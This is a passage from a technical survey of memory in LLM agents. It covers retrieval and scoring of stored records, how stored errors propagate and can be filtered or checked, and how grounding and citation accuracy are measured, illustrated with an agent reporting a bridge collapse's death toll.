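Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* count the successes and failures of procedure *i*, Rel*<sub>i</sub>* is its similarity to the current situation, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the reward for success. Risk*<sub>i</sub>* is the share of its past failures that happened in similar situations, and *C*<sub>fail</sub> is the penalty for failing. A developer could set that penalty high for the bridge agent, since a wrong death toll does more harm than a missing correction. *H<sub>i</sub>* measures uncertainty about the success rate and, with weight *λ*, makes the agent more likely to try little-used procedures. If no procedure scores above a threshold, the agent acts without a procedure. The agent solved 90.3% of unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated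 household that agents explore by typing commands, although that result also reflects how it writes and revises its procedures.

Success counts have a weakness of their own when the agent shows the model several records at once. *MemRL* (2026) first selects records by similarity and then ranks those by a mix of similarity and learned usefulness. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which reimplements the method, gives the update after each task as

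$$Q \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,Q + \alpha\, r$$

where *α* is now a learning rate, and *r* is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Every record in the prompt gets the same update, so a useless record gains credit whenever it appears beside a good one. This is the credit assignment problem again, this time between records instead of steps.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also passes credit from newer records to older ones. When the agent saves a new record, the system notes which older records the agent was using. If the new record later proves useful, the older ones receive a share of the credit, which shrinks with each link in the chain. A plain account of how the agent once found an official count could thus earn credit through the later successes it made possible. This helps the agent keep records that are indirectly useful, but it does not show which records in a prompt were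 useful.

### Retrieving once or at every step

The agent can choose its records once, at the start of a task, or choose again before every action. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, compared the two in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. They filled the store with full trajectories from scripted experts, both successful and unsuccessful, and ranked them by similarity. The one-time search used the task description, while the search at each step also took into account what had happened so far.

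Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, had these success rates with four trajectories in its prompt:

| Tasks | No records | Retrieved once | Retrieved at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all | 4.5% | 64.2% | 63.8% |
| ALFWorld, easy types | 8.2% | 63.5% | 70.6% |
| ALFWorld, hard types | 0% | 65.0% | 55.7% |
| ScienceWorld, all | 10.4% | 33.6% | 35.2% |

Retrieving fresh records at every step helped on the easy types of ALFWorld task and hurt on the hard ones. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from "context churn", in which the agent's past actions stay in the prompt but the examples that led to them disappear. The prompt then contains a half-finished plan without the reason for it. The result varied between models. Qwen 2.5-7B dropped from 83.6% to 76.9% across all ALFWorld tasks, while a long-context version of the same model did worse in ALFWorld and better in ScienceWorld.

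The contents of the store mattered far more than the timing of retrieval. When Ministral attempted hard task types with records of only easy ones, it succeeded 7.1% of the time with one retrieval and 9.3% with repeated retrieval. With a single retrieval, showing the agent more trajectories raised the ALFWorld score from 39.3% with one to 51.0% with two and 64.2% with four, but the ScienceWorld score stopped improving after two. Each extra trajectory also makes the prompt longer and slower to process.

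Retrieving once seems a sensible default for a correction that takes three or four actions. The bridge agent would have reason to search again if officials published a count while it was working. It could then add the new records and keep the old ones, which should avoid the churn, although Ferraz and colleagues did not test this.

### Showing successes or failures

The model can copy a successful record, but a failed one only shows it what to avoid. Ferraz and colleagues put the two kinds under separate headings in the prompt to distinguish them. They then tested whether an agent could learn from its own first attempts at the hard tasks, which in ALFWorld had all failed.

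They gave the records to the ordinary Ministral model and to a version they had trained to use retrieved trajectories. The training used only easy types of task and included retrieved examples in the prompt.

| Records in the store | ALFWorld, ordinary | ALFWorld, trained | ScienceWorld, ordinary | ScienceWorld, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Own first attempts | 0% | 60.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
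| Expert records | 44.3% | 91.8% | 20.3% | 47.9% |
| Expert records and own first attempts | 34.4% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 29.7% |

In ALFWorld, the ordinary model did not improve when given its failures, and it did worse when they were added to expert records. The trained model doubled its success rate with failures alone. This gain may not come entirely from understanding mistakes, because the store held attempts at the same tasks the agent was retrying. A failed trajectory could also show it which cupboard contained the mug. In ScienceWorld, where 2 of the 64 first attempts had succeeded, adding the agent's own attempts to the expert records lowered the trained model's score by 18 points.

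The expert records differed from the agent's own in quality and number as well as outcome, so these results do not settle whether successes are generally better examples than failures. They do suggest that a developer should not assume a model can use a failure just because the prompt labels it as one. For an untrained bridge agent, the motorway record is a safer example than the footbridge record, even if the footbridge record is labelled "this post failed".

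### Checking whether a past case fits the present

An action that succeeded in a similar past case can still fail if the current situation differs in a detail that the ranking doesn't account for. In ALFWorld, the command to put a mug in a cabinet works only if the agent is holding the mug. Otherwise the simulation returns "Nothing happens", and the agent may not work out why.

*RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes an agent that checks for such mismatches. Before each action, ordinary code updates a short summary, called the belief state, of where the agent is, what it is holding, which containers are open and where it last saw each object. The agent then collects past records with a similar goal and rules from a hand-written manual. A filter drops any record that began with a full hand if the agent's hand is now empty, and vice versa. Finally, the system removes records that contradict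 a rule and attaches a warning to those that might.

The store held 233 entries from practice tasks: 157 lessons from failures, 64 successful sequences of actions, and 12 verified descriptions of what an action requires and does. The agent then had one try at each of 134 new tasks. The full system raised the success rate from 35.8% to 59.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and from 86.6% to 98.5% for the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

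For the small model, Yuan and colleagues also tested the rules and the records separately. "Look" tasks ask the agent to examine an object under a lamp, "Place" tasks to put an object somewhere, and "Cool" tasks to chill it first:

| Version | All (134 tasks) | Look (18) | Place (24) | Cool (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.8% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Records only | 41.0% | 11.1% | 70.8% | 52.4% |
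| Rules only | 50.7% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Full system | 59.7% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 47.6% |

Records of past episodes alone more than doubled the success rate on Place tasks but cut successes on Look tasks from 10 of 18 to 2. Yuan and colleagues conclude that past episodes help reliably only after the agent filters them by its current state and checks them against explicit rules. The full system made up the loss on Look tasks but did worse than rules alone on Cool tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute the worse result to stored lessons from failures that conflicted with the rules.

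The filter's share of the recovery is less clear. Turning it off lowered the full system's score by 6.0 points, so it helps. But it also lowered the records-only version's score by 3.7 points, which suggests that the filter was already running when the Look score collapsed. Resolving conflicts between records and rules may matter more. Without that step, rules and records together reached only 47.8%, less than rules alone. The statistical evidence for adding records to rules is also weak. In the one variant that Yuan and colleagues tested for significance, records raised the score from 50.7% to 53.0%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.78).

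For the bridge agent, the belief state might include whether officials have published a count. The motorway record ranked first above, but it shows the agent quoting an official count. If officials haven't published one by 13:15, a filter should drop that record, and the agent would do better with a record of it reporting a provisional toll.

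## How stored mistakes spread and how they can be checked

A well-chosen record can still be wrong. If a judging model had approved the bridge agent's afternoon post, the store would have kept a mistake as an example to copy until officials corrected the toll that evening. Researchers have followed such records over hundreds of tasks and tested three remedies: filtering records before saving them, saving no lessons, and checking each lesson against the world before saving it.

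### Following, propagation and reproduction

Experience following is an agent's tendency to repeat what it did in a retrieved record when the current task resembles the one in that record. Xiong, Lin and colleagues named the effect in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). They measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved tasks and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. For an agent that writes code, they compared outputs with a plagiarism detector. The two similarities rose together, but this alone does not prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar answers. The paper's experiments with good and bad records are stronger evidence.

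Following a retrieved record helps when the record is good. After a motorway bridge collapse, the agent quoted the official count and the time of that count. When another bridge falls, it retrieves that record and does the same.

Error propagation occurs when an agent retrieves a bad record and repeats its mistake. Suppose that after a train crash the agent posted a bare number from one article, and a lenient judge labelled the post a success. After the next accident, the agent retrieves that record and again relies on one article. It saves the new post too, so its next search returns two examples of the same mistake.

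Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for an error that reappears when a model writes a new lesson from trajectories that an older lesson shaped. Suppose the store contains the lesson "the newest article has the right toll". The agent follows it when posting about three accidents and saves the three trajectories. A developer deletes the bad lesson. Later the model reads the trajectories, finds that the agent always used the newest article and that two of the posts stayed up, and writes the same lesson again.

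A developer who finds a propagated error can delete the records that contain it. A reproduced error is harder to remove because it can return even after the developer deletes every faulty lesson.

### What happens when an agent saves everything

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It had 2,392 questions and saw four past records with each.
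- AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds. It had 2,000 cases, saw one record with each, and succeeded if its path stayed close enough to the correct one.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic. It had 1,200 cases and saw three records with each.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 example records and followed one of four rules for adding its own: add nothing, add everything, add what a language model approved, or add only what a strict evaluator approved. The strict evaluator stood in for a careful human reviewer. Xiong and colleagues simulated it by comparing each output with the known correct answer, which an agent in real use would not have. The table gives the success rate under each rule, with the final number of records in brackets.

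| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Add what the correct answer confirms | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Saving everything was the worst rule for all three agents. The health-records agent ended with 24 times as many records as it started with and did worse than if it had added none. For the network agent, the first three rules gave almost the same result, and differences that small could easily be due to chance on 1,200 cases.

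GPT-4o-mini is well behind current models. Xiong and colleagues saw the same trends in the driving test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but those models are also old, and a stronger model may be better at ignoring a bad example.

### Why the quality of the label decides the result

The model's filter for the health-records agent was very loose, accepting an answer whenever the agent itself signalled that the task was complete. The agent got about 750 of the 2,392 questions right (31.4%), but the filter added 1,781 records, so at least 1,000 of those must have been wrong. The agent still did more than twice as well as when it saved everything, presumably because a larger share of its records was correct.

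In the driving test, the judging model's filter left 1,161 records and the accurate filter left 1,178. The agent's success rate was 37.0% with the first and 50.9% with the second, so the number of records cannot explain the difference. The judging model's instructions were to accept small or partial movements as long as the car generally headed toward its goal and avoided collisions. With the records this model accepted, the agent did worse than with its original 180.

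Xiong and colleagues also compared each version of the driving agent with one that retrieved the same examples but saw the correct path instead of the stored one. Agents that saved everything, or relied on the model's filter, fell further behind their corrected versions as the run went on. The agent with the accurate filter started behind its corrected version but later overtook it. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence of error propagation, because the two versions differed only in whether the examples contained the agent's own errors.

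Deleting records depends on labels as well. One method removes a record that the agent has retrieved at least five times if the average result of those tasks is too low:

$$\frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{m=1}^{n_i} u_m \le \beta$$

Here *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tasks in which the agent retrieved record *i*, *u<sub>m</sub>* is the score on the *m*-th of those tasks, and *β* is a threshold. With accurate labels, the health-records agent used a threshold of 0.7, so a record that accompanied three successes in five tasks would go. The effect of this rule on top of filtering was:

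| Labels used for filtering and deletion | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's judgement | 31.4% → 32.0% | 37.0% → 34.0% | 60.7% → 53.1% |
| The correct answer | 38.9% → 42.7% | 50.9% → 51.8% | 63.3% → 67.7% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the labels were accurate. Part of the gain came from removing records that seemed relevant but gave the agent little to follow, a problem that Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. When a model supplied the labels, the same rule lowered the network agent's score by more than 7 points and left it well below the version that never added a record. Inaccurate labels do harm here both by letting wrong records in and by causing good ones to be deleted.

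In the published version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored records. The labels take no extra work only if the agent would learn those results anyway. The bridge agent would learn them once officials settle on a count. But a single revision to that count could make several careful posts fail at once, and the good record they relied on could then be labeled bad.

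### Writing lessons afresh and discarding them

Wang and colleagues accept that lessons are useful but question whether an agent should keep them. Their method, Anti-Persistence, saves only trajectories and outcomes. When a task arrives, a model reads a few relevant trajectories and writes advice for that task alone. The system deletes the advice after the attempt and saves the new trajectory with its outcome.

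Advice doesn't always help, so the agent chooses among four options. It can read the retrieved trajectories as they are, or have the model turn them into patterns to copy, an overall plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. To choose, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks in a log of which option it used and how the task turned out. Each option *μ* gets a score:

$$\text{score}(\mu) = A_\mu + c \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_\mu}}$$

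Here *A<sub>μ</sub>* is the average reward on the similar tasks where the agent used option *μ*. Each reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if the model had to write advice. More similar and more recent tasks count for more. The second term is a bonus for options the agent has rarely tried. In this term, *n* is the number of similar tasks found, *n<sub>μ</sub>* is the number of those that used option *μ*, and *c* sets the size of the bonus.

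Wang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a made-up task in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where the agent must heat an egg and put it on the table. The agent finds ten similar tasks, *c* is 0.5, and writing advice costs 0.20.

| Option | Past uses | Average success | Minus cost | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories as they are | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Patterns to copy | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
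| Overall plan | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Mistakes to avoid | 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

The agent picks the list of mistakes, so it retrieves up to five failed trajectories and one success for contrast. In one failure, the agent had tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, so the model advises against heating anything the agent is not holding. In the actual experiments, writing advice cost only 0.05. To test every option, the agent tried them in turn during the first three rounds of practice and later chose at random a tenth of the time.

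The experiments used three open models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted new tasks with its store frozen. These are the average success rates across the nine combinations of model and test:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Trajectories and outcomes, with fresh advice for each task (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
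| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |

Anti-Persistence beat trajectories alone in all nine combinations, and it beat every method tested in seven. Adding stored lessons to trajectories lowered the average by about 4 points, so the lessons apparently did more harm than good even when the agent could read the original evidence beside them. The results may overstate Anti-Persistence's advantage, because Wang and colleagues varied four of its settings and the default was the best value tested for each. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, changing how quickly old results lose weight lowered success in ALFWorld from 96.0% to between 87.3% and 90.0%, which is still above the 84.4% for trajectories alone, but by a much smaller margin.

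The comparison with stored trajectories also mixes two changes, since Anti-Persistence writes advice and chooses when to do so. A narrower experiment kept both features and changed only whether the agent saved the advice for later tasks:

| Model and test | Advice discarded | Advice saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
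| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice gave better results than saving it in every comparison. The gap was widest for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld, where saving the advice halved the success rate, leaving it slightly below the 29.3% that the same model scored with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger model on these tests, lost much less. Each figure averages only three runs, but most of the differences are large compared with the variation between runs.

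### The feedback that remains

These results show that saved lessons can hurt performance, but not that error reproduction is the cause. The lessons might instead be too general or take up space in the prompt. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that did not. They then traced each new lesson's ancestors, meaning the lessons that were in the prompt when the agent produced the trajectories behind the new one. In most of the six settings they examined, new lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

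That fits the theory, but task difficulty could produce the same pattern. An agent might retrieve a lesson mostly on difficult tasks, fail because they are difficult, and later write another lesson that it also retrieves mostly on difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues say that the audit cannot establish cause. Error reproduction is therefore plausible but has only suggestive evidence, while experiments directly support error propagation.

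For a single new lesson, they write the chance that a flagged ancestor leads to another flagged lesson in the store as a product:

$$P = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here *q* is the chance that the model reads trajectories shaped by a flagged lesson, *α* is the chance that it then writes another flagged lesson, and *η* is the chance that the system saves it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one new lesson in ten repeats the cycle. A filter lowers *η*, and Anti-Persistence reduces it to zero because it saves no lessons.

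Feedback can still spread through saved trajectories after the system deletes it. Suppose the bridge agent receives temporary advice to trust the newest article. The system deletes the advice after the post, but the saved trajectory shows the agent opening the newest article and copying its number. If the post is wrongly labeled a success, the model may later read that trajectory and give the same advice. The agent therefore still needs accurate outcome labels.

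### Checking a lesson before saving it

Another approach is to test a lesson directly. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, gives this job to a separate curator, an agent that starts work after each task ends. The curator reads the trajectory, the grade and any related records, and proposes a lesson. If it is unsure whether the lesson is right, general enough or still current, it checks the live environment, for example by querying the database. It then saves, narrows, corrects or drops the lesson. The curator can read the environment but not change it, and the agent that does the tasks cannot write to the memory store.

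The main test comes from CLBench, which Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built to measure whether agents improve with experience. It covers six areas, including software, disease forecasting and strategy games, and in each one the tasks share a hidden structure that the agent can discover as it goes. To separate learning from ability, the benchmark compares an agent's average reward with its history, *r*<sub>with</sub>, and without it, *r*<sub>without</sub>:

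$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

An agent that scores 0.2 without its history and 0.4 with it, where the maximum *r*<sub>max</sub> is 1, has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the prompt, had about this gain and beat every system with a dedicated memory. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often kept early false beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

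Suresh and colleagues used the database task, in which an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in dollars and others in cents. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. It scores 1 − *q*/15 for a correct answer after *q* queries and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct answer is worth 0.87 after two queries and 0.40 after nine. With GPT-5.4 in every role, five runs of each version gave these averages, with 95% intervals:

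| Version | Correct | Total reward | Queries per question | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39% ± 4 | 8.6 ± 0.8 | 8.8 | $3.38 |
| All past trajectories in the prompt | 61% ± 11 | 21.4 ± 3.8 | 3.0 | $2.01 |
| Curator without checks | 70% ± 16 | 20.0 ± 6.5 | 5.6 | $1.99 |
| Curator with checks | 73% ± 5 | 22.6 ± 2.1 | 4.7 | $1.68 |

Suresh and colleagues lead with the rise from 39% with no memory to 73% with the full system. Ordinary memory reached 70%, and its interval, from 54% to 86%, contains the interval for the version with checks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that memory helps, but only weak evidence that the checks improve on it. Results varied less between runs with checks, which would be valuable if it held over more than five runs.

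Checking can change what a curator saves. After a wrong answer about average prices, the curator without checks saved a warning that 52.96 was wrong and 96.23 was right, but not how to calculate the right figure. The curator with checks saved a procedure that named the tables to join and the rows to keep. In one example that Suresh and colleagues selected, an agent needed nine queries to answer a question with ordinary memory and two with checked memory.

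### Records that go out of date

Halfway through the test, after question 20, the database changes without warning. Some tables are renamed, some columns are split, and some deleted entries are marked as deleted but left in place. According to one saved lesson, musical instrument brands were in a table called `attrs_g3`. This was correct when the curator saved it, and no filter could have rejected it at the time. After the change, no table had that name. The curator with checks had a lesson with the new name, `product_attributes_g3`.

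The average reward was higher with checks even before the database changed, at 0.541 over the first 20 questions compared with 0.486 without checks. The totals imply averages of about 0.589 and 0.514 for the last 20, so the lead grew only from 0.055 to 0.075. In a separate test of 30 questions where the database never changed, checks raised the average reward from 0.673 to 0.748 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.696 to 0.721 with Claude Opus 4.7. Much of the benefit, if it is real, seems to come from filling gaps in lessons, with repairs to outdated ones adding a little more.

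Ordinary memory also recovered from the change better than might be expected, probably because a query to a missing table returns an error, from which the agent can learn at once that its record is out of date. Outdated news produces no such error. A morning article that reports 4 deaths still opens normally in the evening, when the count may have changed, and a lesson such as "the police post counts on their news page" may fail without an error if the police start posting somewhere else.

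The checks also leave a gap because the curator works after each task, so the agent answering question 21 would still have had only lessons from before the change. Even a correct update may not prevent mistakes. In a test described in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions even though it was guaranteed all the evidence it needed. Judging models attributed 16 of those failures to state drift, in which a model loses track of something that has changed, though human reviewers tended to find less drift. It would still be sensible for a curator to replace an outdated lesson instead of saving the new one next to it.

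### What each remedy costs and assumes

Filtering is the remedy that takes the least computation, since it needs at most one extra judgement per task and leaves a smaller store to search. It depends on someone or something recognising a bad record when the agent saves it. A better judge may be enough in some settings. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review new lessons before an agent saved them, success in WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the approved lessons to an agent that used Anti-Persistence, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They report no measure of uncertainty for either result, but the second suggests that a lesson can pass a good reviewer and still make an agent less successful.

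Anti-Persistence, which discards lessons, averaged 9.3 model calls per task across the nine combinations, against 9.5 for stored trajectories and 10.2 for stored lessons. It assumes that the store contains relevant trajectories and that the model can write good advice from them each time. It also loses lessons that have proved reliable. In a test with 30 tasks on simulated apps, Wang and colleagues gave an agent either correct or deliberately wrong lessons. The agent completed 23% of tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct ones (about five more tasks) and 20% with wrong ones (about one fewer).

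Discarding doesn't protect against change either. Anti-Persistence gives less weight to old results when it chooses among its four options, but not when it retrieves trajectories. After the database changed, such an agent could still retrieve a trajectory that used the old table name.

The cost of rechecking is unknown because Suresh and colleagues tracked the curator's costs separately and did not report them. The $1.68 in the table covers only the agent that answers questions. Checking saved that agent $0.31 over 40 questions, so it is worthwhile only if the extra work costs less than that or if the better answers justify the difference. In a second test, on 90 consulting tasks, checks raised the average reward in five of six sets of documents, again with overlapping intervals.

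Rechecking also assumes that the agent can look up the answer safely. A curator can find out which table contains brand names, and the bridge agent's curator could open the police website to confirm where counts appear. But it would need the outcomes of many posts to judge whether waiting for an official count is worth the delay, because it could not look that up.

The three remedies can work together, though none of these papers compares all three on the same tasks. The bridge agent could save trajectories, write new advice for each post, and check any stored web address before relying on it. It would still depend on the outcome label, and its best protection may be to leave the label on the 13:15 post blank until officials settle on a count. It then could not copy a false success during the afternoon, but it would also learn nothing from its first posts while the story is changing fastest.

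## What it means for a claim to be grounded

A claim is grounded if a passage the agent retrieved supports it, whether or not the agent links to that passage. A passage supports a claim if, read fairly, it establishes that claim. A claim is cited if the text attaches a source to it, usually a link. It is true if it matches what happened, and complete enough if it leaves out nothing that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. A claim can have some of these properties without the others, though people often treat them as one.

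### Hard cases from the bridge

Suppose that 6 people died and that officials published this count at 18:40. The agent could have written any of these posts during the day:

| Post and source | Cited | Supported | True | Complete enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six people died." A guess, with no link | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Seven people died." Links to an afternoon article that gives 7 as a fact | Yes | Yes | No | No |
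| "Six people died." Links to a morning article that gives 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Four people died." Links to an article that reports "at least 4" deaths, "according to police" | Yes | In part | No | No |
| "At noon, a rescue worker put the toll at 7." Posted at 19:00, with a link to the interview | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The guess is correct, but readers can't check it, and a wrong guess would look just the same.

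The post that gives a toll of 7 passes any check that only compares it with its source, so somebody also has to assess the source. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a method that splits an answer into small units, checks each against the cited evidence, and notes whether the supporting source is credible. This would catch a false toll from an unreliable blog but might miss this one, because a good newspaper can print a wrong number on the day of an accident.

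The link to the morning article opens a real page about the right bridge, but a reader who follows it will find a 4 and may decide that the correction is wrong. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, have had a similar problem. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the Miami Herald's reprint of a New York Times article, describes an overview that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages the overview linked to, one gave no opening date, one was inexact, and one gave both 1986 and 1987, so it established neither year.

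Dropping "at least" turns a minimum into a total. If the count reaches six, "at least four people died" is still true, but most readers would take "four people died" to be false. "According to police" tells readers whose word they are relying on. The article directly establishes what the police said, but it establishes the number of deaths only if the police were right.

Models may miss attributions in text they read. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) tested 13 models on 43 news articles in which trained students had marked 645 attributions to sources. Only two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified sourced statements with 80% accuracy. Both models are now old. The test also measured only reading, so it does not show how often a model drops an attribution when it writes.

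Every word of the last post is accurate and the link supports it, but at 19:00 the post gives readers a number that officials had already replaced.

### Splitting a text into claims and checking them

To measure support, an evaluator splits a text into individual claims, pairs each with a passage, and judges whether the passage establishes it. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to do the splitting. One sentence gave the rate of a disease as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women, and GPT-4 split it into two claims, one for each sex. A doctor checked 330 claims extracted this way and found that all of them were in the original answers and that GPT-4 had missed only 6 others.

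Splitting can also change the meaning. If "police said at least 4 people died and 10 were hurt" becomes "4 people died" and "10 people were hurt", the judge checks two claims that nobody made. Each piece has to keep its qualifiers.

The result also depends on how much text is judged as a single unit. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and counted it as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were supported. A paragraph with one supported sentence and one invented sentence would pass this test, whereas a claim-by-claim count would record the error.

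Wu and colleagues compared every claim in an answer with every source in it, rather than only with the source attached to the claim, so an answer with three claims and two sources gave six pairs. They did this because they found it hard to tell which source was meant to support which claim. Some models put a footnote after each statement, and others put a list of links at the end.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses a test from earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues. The judge puts "according to the cited web pages" in front of the claim and decides whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. "According to this article, seven people died" passes if the article gives 7, even if that number is wrong. Each citation can support a claim fully, partially or not at all.

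### Measuring support on a four-claim note

The simplest measure is the share of claims that the note's cited sources support, wherever in the note those sources appear:

$$\text{share supported} = \frac{\text{claims that the cited sources support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Citation recall is stricter because it considers only the citations attached to each claim:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their own citations fully support}}{\text{claims that need support}}$$

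Liu, Zhang and Liang hold that every statement about the outside world needs support, even if it seems obvious. They exempt only things like questions to the user and a chatbot's remarks about itself.

Citation precision measures how many of the citations are useful:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of citations, and *T*<sub>full</sub> is the number that fully support their claim. *T*<sub>part</sub> is the number that partly support their claim, counted only when the claim's citations fully support it together and none does alone.

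Suppose the bridge agent writes a longer note at 19:00 with these four claims:

| Claim | Attached citations | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Officials put the death toll at 6. | Official statement, morning article | The statement gives 6. The article gives 4. |
| 2. That is one fewer than the toll reported at noon. | Official statement, noon article | The statement gives only the 6 and the article only the 7. |
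| 3. The bridge fell at 8:10. | Noon article | The noon article gives no time. The morning article gives 8:10. |
| 4. The bridge passed an inspection last year. | None | No source mentions an inspection. |

Together, the cited sources support claims 1, 2 and 3, so the share supported is 3/4, or 75%. Claim 3 has the wrong article attached, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the note's five citations, one fully supports claim 1 and two jointly support claim 2, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the judge looked at one source at a time, as in Wu and colleagues' method, claim 2 would fail and the share supported would drop from 75% to 50%.

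An agent could raise its recall by citing every page it found for every claim, but its precision would fall sharply. It could also reach 100% precision by citing a source for one easy claim and none for the others. Evaluators therefore often report both measures or their harmonic mean, *F*<sub>1</sub>, which is 55% for this note.

None of these measures depends on whether a claim is true. The post "Seven people died", with its link to the afternoon article, has perfect precision and recall. Citations can also improve much more than correctness does. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Generative Agent*, Ji, Liu and colleagues built an agent that saves an answer if a model judges it correct and properly cited, then retrieves the closest match as an example for the next question. With GPT-4 on one set of questions, citation recall rose from 68.5% to 84.7% and precision from 75.6% to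 85.2%, but the score for correct answers rose only from 41.3% to 42.6%. The agent also criticised and revised its drafts, so the stored examples may account for only part of the improvement.

Some tests score the answer and its citation together. CiteVQA, a benchmark of 1,897 questions about PDF documents, gives no credit for a right answer with a wrong citation, according to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*.

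### Errors of judging models

Most large studies use a model as the judge, because they have tens of thousands of pairs to check. In Wu and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88.0% of 284 pairs. The doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. The model was therefore about as reliable as a single doctor on this task, and some pairs probably have no clear answer.

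An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge tends to be too strict or too lenient. Agnoli and colleagues used a public classifier called HallOumi and had people check 100 of its decisions. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people found supported (76.1% sensitivity) and rejected 30 of the 33 they found unsupported (90.9% specificity). It was too strict, so a raw count of its verdicts would make the citations look worse than they were.

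The size of this error can be estimated. If *p* is the real share of supported statements, the judge accepts most of those and also wrongly accepts a few of the others:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sens} \cdot p + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - p)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

HallOumi accepted 47.1% of the statements in the full study, so the corrected share is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 56.7%. The 95% interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, mainly because the correction depends on only 100 human judgements.

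Even a perfect judge can give the wrong verdict on a news claim if the source page has changed. Suppose the agent posts a figure of 7 with a link to the article that reported it, and the newspaper changes the figure on that page to 6 that evening. A judge who opens the link the next day will find that the page contradicts the post. The agent can avoid this by saving the passage it used and the time it read the page.

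### Two studies from 2025

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, April 2025) reports the full medical study, which put 800 questions to seven models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

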